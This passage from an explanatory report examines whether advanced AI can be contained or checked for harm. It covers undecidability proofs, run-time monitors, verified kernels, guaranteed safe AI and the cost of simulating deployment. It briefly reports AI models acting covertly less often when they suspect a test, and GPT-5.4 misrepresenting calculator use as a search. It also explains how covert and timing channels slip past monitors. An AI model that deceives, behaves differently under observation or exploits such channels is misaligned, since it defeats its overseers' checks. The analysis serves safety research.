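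However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall in covert action, from 13 to 0.4 per cent, unless the trained model recognised nearly every test. Suppose it never acted covertly in the tests it recognised. If it still did so 13 per cent of the time in the rest, it would have had to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests to bring its overall rate down to 0.4 per cent. If it recognised only half of them, its rate in the other half would have been 0.8 per cent, still far below 13. We cannot determine how many tests it recognised from its written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

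A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also behave worse, as when Claude models mistook real organisations' systems for part of an exercise. A model may do things in an obvious simulation that it would refuse to do in the real world, so test results can exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

Testers could give a model a live internet connection instead of a simulated world, as the AI Security Institute did in July 2026, but anything the model did wrong could then affect people who had not agreed to take part.

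## Checking a program for harm before it runs

Tests in a simulated world show only how an AI behaved in those tests. It would be more reassuring to examine the program and learn what it would do before anyone runs it. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. The title of their paper makes the stronger claim that superintelligence cannot be contained, which depends on an unusual definition of containment.

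They define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and "allows it otherwise". A sealed computer that never lets anything out meets only the first condition, because it also blocks harmless actions. In the 2021 version of the argument, they begin by supposing that people already have a perfect box, and ask whether experts who studied an AI inside it could verify that it was harmless enough to let out.

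They divide the filter into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm. It blocks the program if the answer is TRUE and lets it run if the answer is FALSE.

Suppose R is a program that operates the gates of a dam, and D is everything its sensors report. Control would let R run on most days but block it whenever it would flood the town below. Control is easy to write once the harm checker, Harm, exists. The hard part is writing Harm, because it must always finish and always be right.

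### The proof

The proof shows that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. It uses a program called HarmHumans, which does something harmful in a finite time. Alfonseca and colleagues build this into a second program, HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I for T. HaltHarm first runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. It gives the right answer, in a finite time, for every program and every input.
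2. It must therefore give the right answer about HaltHarm, whatever T and I are.
3. If T eventually halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and harms people. The right answer is TRUE.
4. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The right answer is FALSE.
5. The checker's answer about HaltHarm is therefore TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
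6. Anyone with the checker could use it to find out whether any program halts on any input. No algorithm can do that, so there is no perfect harm checker.

If T were the program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, a perfect harm checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have tried to do for centuries.

The proof is correct, and it works for any definition of harm that includes at least one action a program can take, even printing the letter A. Its fourth step also assumes a perfect box, since T can do no harm only because it is completely isolated. That assumption is legitimate for an abstract machine, but it confirms that the theorem is about predicting what programs do and does not show that a box must fail.

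### Viruses and Rice's theorem

A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the paper's argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it accepts exactly one password. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

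Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly when they apply it to any property that some programs have and others lack. Many properties of a program's text are easy to check, such as whether it is longer than a thousand characters or contains an instruction to open a network connection. Engineers can sometimes use such a check for safety, by choosing a textual property that guarantees something about the program's behaviour. For example, if a language has only one instruction for sending data, a program that does not contain that instruction will not use it.

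In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984; not the Cohen who designed BoMAI) used a different argument to show that perfect virus detection is impossible. He imagined a program that runs the virus detector on itself. If the detector labels it a virus, the program does nothing, and if the detector labels it harmless, the program infects other programs, so the detector is wrong either way. The same argument works for harm, with a program that runs Harm on itself and does the opposite of what Harm predicts.

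Fred Cohen suggested accepting a virus detector that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses. He pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, although no single detector can catch every virus. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces the question of whether a program is a virus with a risk assessment that an algorithm can complete for a large class of program behaviours.

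Antivirus software has been useful despite the impossibility proof, partly because people can recover when it misses a virus. They study the virus, update the detector and repair the damage, which they may not be able to do if a check misses a harmful superintelligence.

### From every program to one AI

The theorem covers all programs, and a superintelligence is only one of them. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume (their Assumption 2) that the AI's program can simulate a universal machine, that its input includes everything such a machine could receive, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containment, as they define it, is incomputable.

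This is partly right, because HaltHarm is itself a single program, and all the difficulty comes from its input. A fixed AI could therefore be just as hard to check if it ran any program somebody gave it and harmed people once that program finished.

Assumption 2 requires only that the AI be able to run any program and that a harmful operation exist. An interpreter that can run every program but always skips the harmful operation would meet all three conditions. It would harm nobody on any input, so the correct answer to whether it causes harm would always be FALSE. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that, on some inputs, the outcome of an arbitrary computation would determine whether the AI did harm.

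CSER makes a related objection, that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet people choose what to calculate for reasons others can partly understand.

This objection was easier to make in 2021 than it is now. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, but the agents of 2026 routinely write programs and run them. Engineers train the neural network that chooses those programs instead of coding its behavior by hand, so they cannot simply leave out the part that runs dangerous ones. They can still design the container to restrict what any running program can do.

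In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses and never changes. He thinks the case that matters is the worst one, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Every improvement creates a new program, so an earlier proof may no longer apply. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve an AI once and then leave it alone. It is less serious if a checker must approve each improvement before the AI can install it, though the checker might then delay safe improvements.

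### A checker that needs its own box

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a harm checker must simulate the program. They reason that the check itself must not harm anyone, so the checker has to run R on D in isolation to see what would happen. They do not prove this, and the theorem does not depend on it, since it rules out a perfect checker of any kind.

We can sometimes prove that a program is harmless without running it. Suppose a program starts with the number 0, keeps adding 2, and does something harmful if it ever reaches 7. Simulating a billion steps shows only what happens in those steps. But the program starts with an even number, and adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number, so it can never reach 7, no matter how many steps it runs.

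The paper's abstract also calls the simulation theoretically impossible, but a universal machine can simulate any program on any input. No simulation can guarantee a verdict, however, because the program may run for ever and the observer may never know whether it is about to stop.

Still, the claim may be true in practice for a superintelligence. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network would do in the outside world, so predicting its behavior might require running a copy and watching it. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the paper, describes the imagined safeguard as an algorithm that simulates the AI first and halts it if it seems harmful.

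Checking an AI by running an exact copy of it is circular, because the copy needs as strong a container as the original. Operators who have such a container could have put the original in it, and without one, running the check is as dangerous as running the AI.

The check also has to produce a report, and a long one would give the copy as much opportunity to influence its readers as an oracle's open-ended answer. If the report is a single bit, as with Christiano's encrypted verifier, the operators can erase everything else, which makes containment easier than when a system must repeatedly release useful work. A predictive simulation could therefore be useful to people who trust their container for an hour but not for a year.

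But the single bit decides whether the AI is released, so a hostile copy has every reason to make it favourable. If the simulated surroundings are exact, the copy will do whatever the original would do, and the forecast will be right for as long as the simulation continues. If they are not exact, the copy may recognise the test and behave well.

An exact simulation of the AI's surroundings would have to include people. The paper treats D as one input describing the state of the world, but a real AI keeps receiving new input that depends on what it has already done. To forecast the effects of the AI's advice, the simulation would have to predict how readers would respond and what the AI would tell them next.

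### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. People could manage with much less.

Engineers could study one program at a time. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a particular program, and they can write the program to make those consequences easier to predict. CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice, and it considers the unintended consequences of complex programs a major source of risk.

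Another possibility is a checker that refuses doubtful cases. It searches for up to an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, and approves the program only if it finds one. It always finishes and, if its proofs are sound, never approves a harmful program.

The theorem implies that the checker must also refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, someone could correct it with a list of those programs, and the result would be the perfect checker that cannot exist. For operators who care more about safety than usefulness, this is a much better position than the paper's title suggests. In practice, the checker's usefulness depends on whether it can approve the programs they want to run.

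The supplier of a program can help by providing the proof, as Hal might have done for its successor in Christiano's scheme. In proof-carrying code, an approach from the 1990s, a simple checker tests the supplier's proof before the program runs, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier.

In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, says that people would not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI. A deadline would solve this problem. If the checker had to answer within an hour and silence counted as a refusal, people would know the result by the end of the hour.

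Operators could also limit the question to a fixed period. It is decidable whether a program will carry out a forbidden instruction in its first million steps, because they can run those steps in isolation and check. The program might carry it out on the next step, so their approval would have to expire after a million steps. This works when the harm is an instruction that the checker can recognise, but not when the program prints a flawed design that kills people after somebody builds it ten years later.

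Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge some of this. After stating that containment is incomputable, they note that researchers have made progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions. They conclude that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful.

This concession is too pessimistic about checkers that refuse doubtful cases, because all of their errors can be refusals of harmless programs, which endanger nobody directly. It is also too optimistic, because a low average error rate gives little protection if a superintelligence is searching for the cases that the checker gets wrong.

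They also reject formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They argue that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and unrestricted programs to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a reasonable objection to trying to prove that the AI itself is harmless. But people can also try to prove things about the machine that runs the AI, which can be small, fixed and simple even if the AI is not.

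### Stopping a program when it breaks a rule

Suppose we replace the harmful part of HaltHarm with an instruction to send a message. No algorithm can determine, for every T and I, whether the program will ever send it. But a monitor can prevent the message without determining whether T halts, by letting the program run and stopping it if it reaches the instruction to send.

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor observes each step a program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break the rule. It knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

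- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can make the run acceptable.
- Every violation happens at a definite point, after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule. It starts in the first, where it allows everything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message and allows everything else.

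| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a file | Yes | The monitor sees the forbidden step coming and can stop it |
| Nobody waits for ever to use a shared resource | No | However long somebody has waited, their turn might still come |
| Nobody waits more than ten seconds | No | The monitor can stop a program but cannot stop time |
| No information about a secret gets out | Not exactly | It depends on what the program would have done with a different secret |

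A monitor cannot enforce "no human is harmed", even though this rule meets the same three conditions as the ten-second rule. An injury, like an excessive wait, happens at a definite moment, but a monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. An injury may follow from a program's output, and stopping the program after it has released that output does not take the output back. For example, if an AI has already given an engineer a faulty design for a bridge, switching off the AI will not prevent the bridge from collapsing.

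The monitor could instead block the design before the engineer sees it, but it would first have to predict whether the bridge would stand, who would use it, and whether anyone would notice the fault. These are the same forecasts that Harm was supposed to make.

The rule "no message leaves" avoids all this because sending happens on a machine the monitor controls. But the rule works only if its definition of sending covers every way the program can send a message, which is Lampson's problem of listing the channels. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

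Even a complete list does not stop all information from leaving. Suppose a program sends the same blank message at noon if a secret bit is 0 and at one o'clock if it is 1. The leak exists only because the two runs differ, and a monitor sees only one of them. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as requiring a blank message at noon every day and sending one itself if the program doesn't. Stricter rules also block harmless behaviour, and the strictest would not let the program run at all.

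Finally, the monitor has to observe every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be isolated so that the program cannot tamper with it. Run-time enforcement therefore needs a container too, but this container only has to keep the AI away from the monitor, which is a small program that never changes. People may be able to prove that the container does this.

### A kernel with a proof

The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of memory and which may exchange messages. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission.

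These proofs hold for any program that runs on the kernel, however clever it is, so nobody has to predict what an AI would do. The halting problem does not rule them out, because they cover about 8,700 lines of code designed for verification.

The proofs rely on assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly, though researchers later extended it to the compiled code for some processors. The information-flow proof does not cover timing, so it does not rule out timing channels, one of the oldest kinds of covert channel.

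*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. The proofs were correct, but the hardware did not behave as they assumed. A superintelligence that knows physics well might find more differences between the hardware and the assumptions in a proof.

A kernel also enforces only the permissions someone has chosen. OpenAI let its agents use a package service, so even a correct kernel would have let their requests through. Verification would have helped only if it had also covered the package service, with a specification that ruled out using it as a message board.

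Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The tests used real systems, including a manned helicopter. The results are encouraging because they show that verified components can withstand skilled human attackers, but a superintelligence would be much more capable than those attackers.

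The other obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes. The original proof took about 20 person-years, or more than two person-years for every thousand lines of C. Ammann writes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with its size. Only the parts of a container that enforce its boundary need a proof, but for a large AI model those could include drivers for specialised chips and high-speed networks, which are far more complicated than a microkernel.

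### Guaranteed safe AI

A verified kernel can guarantee which messages leave a machine, but not what happens once people act on them. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want guarantees about those consequences too. They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, with three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects the world.
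- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

For the dam, the world model would describe rainfall, water flow and the ways a gate can jam. The specification might require the yearly chance of flooding the town to stay below one in a million. An AI could then design a control program and supply a proof that it meets this requirement. The proof would not have to establish anything about the AI's motives. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how the AI is built or contained. A contained AI could send out control programs with proofs, and the operators could discard any program whose proof failed.

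This approach does not conflict with the undecidability theorem, because the verifier does not have to give an answer for every program. It also replaces the vague question of whether people will be harmed with a precise question about events in a model.

Without a model of the world, a verifier can prove only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, and most of what people care about happens after the output. Engineers can write a suitable model by hand for systems such as aircraft controllers. For an AI that deals with the public or the economy, they would probably have to build one with machine learning and then find a way to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds of model by how much safety they would give. A simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics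 are higher still.

Even a perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to tell whether a program is harmful. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws alone.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, and point out that an accurate one would itself be a human-level AI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. At the dam, the proof could assume that an operator might open any gate at any time.

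The same method works badly for advice, such as a report an AI writes for a government. If the range includes every way ministers could misuse the report, hardly any informative report would pass. If the range is narrower, the guarantee holds only if ministers stay within it, and the persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that they would.

### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer first that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. The guarantee then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

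(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee from a proof covering 1,000 steps has about a 99.9 per cent chance of holding if ε is one in a million, but only a 37 per cent chance if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful if people can estimate ε, but that is hardest in unfamiliar situations, which powerful AI is likely to create often.

Their second answer is that a dangerous AI would have to make complicated plans that reliably succeed. If an AI can predict the world that well, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems right, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody else can read. People could ask the AI to write it out, but they would then need a way to find deliberate mistakes in it.

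They also reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. This is an advantage, but some methods rely on much simpler beliefs than others. For example, a verified kernel requires assumptions about a processor, while a guarantee about economic advice requires assumptions about an economy.

Others agree that the model is the weak point. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety in its research agenda but says that sound models of this kind "remain challenging to construct". *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a model safe to rely on. Mistakes in what a system observes or remembers, or in how it carries out a plan, can also lead to unsafe decisions, and some of these mistakes persist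 when the system updates itself.

Harm is also hard to define formally, so people writing a specification may use a substitute that is easier to measure and usually accompanies harm. A capable AI that optimises for the substitute can satisfy it and still cause the harm it was meant to rule out. For example, a specification for the dam that mentioned only the water level in the town would permit a control program that flooded the farms upstream.

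Of the components, the verifier benefits most from progress in AI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a proof-finding AI only on texts about mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a program that checks proofs. This is also a form of containment, and an unusually favourable one, because the AI needs to know nothing about people. The proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines. People need to understand exactly what an accepted proof establishes, but not the proof itself.

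### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", which here means software rather than a person who reads the AI's output.

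The plan changed because AI advanced faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary commercial models to soon acquire many of the same skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the project into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

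The programme's prospects for controlling AI changed more fundamentally. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can use such an AI directly, a verified gate around one copy gives much less protection. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027.

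*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model of their surroundings and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure how much some simplified models differ from the originals, but the combined system is still a proposal.

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Its designers would have to specify which traffic may pass, but would not need a formal definition of harm or a model of how people behave.

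## What a faithful simulation would cost

The undecidability proof doesn't rule out a check that covers only a fixed number of steps, but such a check may still require more computing power than the operators have. They would have to repeat the AI's own computation, and each thing they don't know about the situation the AI will face multiplies the computation required.

### No general shortcut

A universal machine needs at least about T steps to simulate T steps of a program, and usually more, because it has to keep looking up the program's instructions. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) uses a classic construction in which a Turing machine with two tapes simulates one with any number of tapes in about T log T steps. When T is a million, the logarithm is about 20, so the simulation takes about 20 million steps, up to a constant factor. The overhead can be much smaller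 on ordinary computers, since an exact copy of a program runs as fast as the original on the same kind of chip.

Operators would prefer to predict the result in far fewer than T steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, rules this out as a general method. Let n be the length of the input and f(n) a number of steps that a machine can count off without taking much longer than that. Then

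TIME(o(f(n))) ⊊ TIME(f(n) × log f(n))

The left-hand side is the set of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows more slowly than f(n). The right-hand side is the set that an algorithm can solve in about f(n) × log f(n) steps. The symbol between them means that the right-hand set contains every problem in the left-hand set and some others. If f(n) is n², for example, some problem can be solved in about n² × log n steps but not in n^1.9.

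The proof uses the problem of forecasting itself, which is whether a given program will answer yes within a set number of steps. With round numbers it goes like this:

1. Suppose a forecaster can always tell whether a program will answer yes within a million steps, and needs only 900,000 steps to do so.
2. Someone writes a contrary program. It takes the text of any program, uses the forecaster to predict what that program will answer when given its own text, and then answers the opposite.
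3. Copying the text and reversing the answer take another 1,000 steps, so the contrary program always finishes within 901,000.
4. Someone gives the contrary program its own text. If the forecaster predicts yes, the program answers no. If the forecaster predicts anything else, the program answers yes, well within the million steps. The forecaster is wrong either way.

This is Fred Cohen's argument about virus detectors with a time limit added. A forecaster that correctly predicts the contrary program must take at least 999,000 steps, so it saves almost nothing. A faster computer would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of steps.

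The theorem guarantees that some programs have no shortcut, but a particular program may well have one. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion takes a trillion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's behaviour could be predicted with such shortcuts.

Williams proved that a simulation of T steps needs only about √(T log T) cells of memory. For a trillion steps, that is around 6 million cells, ignoring constant factors, whereas the best method of the previous 50 years needed around 25 billion. The new method saves memory by recomputing the same stretches repeatedly, so it doesn't save time. No one yet knows how to extend it to every program on an ordinary computer, which can jump directly to any part of its memory.

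### Unknown inputs and finite memory

One run shows what the program does in one set of circumstances. If k yes-or-no facts about those circumstances are unknown, the operators need 2ᵏ runs to cover every combination. Forty unknown facts require about 1.1 trillion runs, which would take about 35,000 years at one run per second. A million computers would finish in 13 days, but 20 more unknown facts would increase that to over 36,000 years.

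A proof can avoid this by covering many inputs at once, as with the program that keeps adding 2 and never reaches 7. The doubling applies when people have no such proof and must run the program to learn what it does.

A simulation with a step limit also doesn't show what the system does after the limit. In principle, a long enough simulation could, because a real computer, unlike a Turing machine, has limited memory. With n bits of memory, it has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no new input, it will repeat itself for ever once it returns to an earlier state. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops.

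A machine with 100 bits of memory can hold fewer than 13 characters of text. Simulating it until it stops or repeats a state could take about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. For a machine with one gigabyte, the number of possible states has about 2.4 billion digits. Most programs stop or repeat themselves much sooner, but the operators can't assume this of a program they don't understand.

### Busy beavers, then and now

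Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard the check would be in practice by comparing it to a contest between tiny programs. Each entrant is a Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most marks on the tape and eventually halts. A related number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes before it stops.

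Anyone who knew S(n) could determine whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

When the paper appeared in 2021, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. The five-state record holder halted after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other five-state machines had not halted, and nobody had proved that they never would. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to judge than these machines.

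An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that no five-state machine beats the record. Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, has verified the proof. The collaboration first cut about 16.7 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and irrelevant variants. It then wrote "deciders", algorithms that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt. These handled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs.

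One of the 13 machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take over 10²⁶ years to reach that loop, so only a shortcut could show that this machine never halts. Shortcuts also exist for some machines that do halt, such as the six-state record holder, which runs for far too many steps to simulate one by one.

The result shows that people can settle every case in a finite collection even though no single method settles all cases. It answers the question that the paper gave as an example of an open one, but the paper's reasoning still holds, because Alfonseca and colleagues had already noted that undecidability does not rule out an answer for a particular n. Undecidability means that the methods must grow more complex without limit as n increases.

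The problem is much harder with six states. There are about 33 billion machines to consider, and about 1,214 were still undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One of the undecided machines, called Antihydra, follows a simple rule that starts from 8, replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and replaces an odd one with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. The machine halts only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

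A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this below one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody can prove that it won't happen. A safety team would accept those odds if it could trust the estimate. However, Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt, even though somebody has proved that it never does.

The comparison with AI is inexact. The contest is harder in one way, because it covers every machine of a given size, including the hardest to analyze, while operators want to judge one program, whose makers may have tried to make it predictable. It is easier in other ways, because the machines receive no input, don't interact with people, and have instructions that fit on one line. Even so, hundreds of people took about two years to finish the five-state case, and they only had to find out whether each machine stops.

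### People, networks and weather

An AI at work deals with people, networks and physical processes, so a faithful simulation has to model those too and start from their correct state. Small errors in that starting state can grow as the simulation runs.

Weather forecasters face this problem even though they understand the physics and can check their forecasts every day. After about two weeks, a detailed forecast is little better than the average for the season. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

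Researchers at OpenAI have now made similar measurements for AI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. Once the new model was in use, the same graders examined its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all.

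According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to release a chatbot. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

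To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the model's real rates, but theirs did not, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves real users. They estimate that without such differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

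These simulations used the real model and real users' messages, and simulated only one reply at a time. A slightly inaccurate environment still made one forecast wrong by a factor of 21. In a simulation of an AI that acts for months, each inaccurate reply would also change what happened next.

### Checking one agent's day

Today's prices give an idea of what it would cost to repeat an AI's work under different circumstances. One large job with a published token count is the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that he works for Anthropic and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Willison (2026) reports that the job took 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million tokens of output and 72 billion cached reads, and would have cost an ordinary customer about $165,000.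 Cached reads are text that the model has already processed and reads again at a lower price. There are so many of them because an agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step.

Many agents shared this job. Suppose one agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and uses a thousandth of the tokens in a working day. CloudZero, a software company, lists the price as $4 per million new input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached reads.

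| Type of token | Millions used in a day | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 | $4.00 | $23.60 |
| Output | 0.69 | $20.00 | $13.80 |
| Cached reads | 72 | $0.20 | $14.40 |
| Total | | | $51.80 |

Repeating the day once therefore takes little compute. But the operators don't know in advance whether a colleague will approve a request, a server will be down or a customer will complain, and each of these unknowns doubles the number of possible days.

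| Unknown yes-or-no facts | Possible days | Cost of running each day once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $52 |
| 5 | 32 | $1,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $53,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $54 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | $57 trillion |

The operators can reduce these costs. Anthropic discounts work submitted in batches, by half according to CloudZero, although batching suits an agent badly if it needs the result of each step before taking the next. The operators can also simulate the morning just once for all the possible days that differ only in the afternoon. If the ten unknown facts come up one at a time, at the start of ten equal parts of the day, this kind of sharing cuts the cost from $53,000 to about $10,600, although an eleventh fact would still nearly double it.

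The total rises further if another model plays the colleagues and customers, since it may use as many tokens as the agent. A language model's output is also partly random, so one run of each possible day shows only one way the agent might have acted. The agent's work for one day costs $52, and checking it by running each of the 1,024 possible days a hundred times would cost about $5.3 million.

The operators could do all the runs at once, so the check need not take longer than the day itself. $5.3 million would be a small price when deciding whether to let an AI manage a power grid, but spending that much would make no sense for ordinary office work. Even the grid's managers would have to leave nearly everything that might happen out of the simulations.

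### Cheaper checks and what they miss

One way to save money is to study a smaller or older model in place of the real one. Williams and colleagues tested a very cheap version, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Their simulation predicted the actual rate more accurately than this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. But it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An older model is thus a good guide until something changes, and catching changes is the most important part of a safety check. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a forecast based on its predecessor would have missed it.

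A weaker stand-in for a superintelligence will also never produce the plans that only the superintelligence could devise, and those are the plans the operators most need to know about.

Another way to reduce the computation is to simulate a random sample of the possible days. This works well for common behaviour, because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possibilities. It works badly for rare behaviour, because something that happens with probability p in each run takes 1/p runs on average to see once, and about 3/p runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

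Suppose the agent does something disastrous on one day in 10,000. The operators would have to simulate about 30,000 days to be reasonably sure of seeing it, which would cost around $1.6 million. A company that used 1,000 of these agents would see it about every ten days in real use. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

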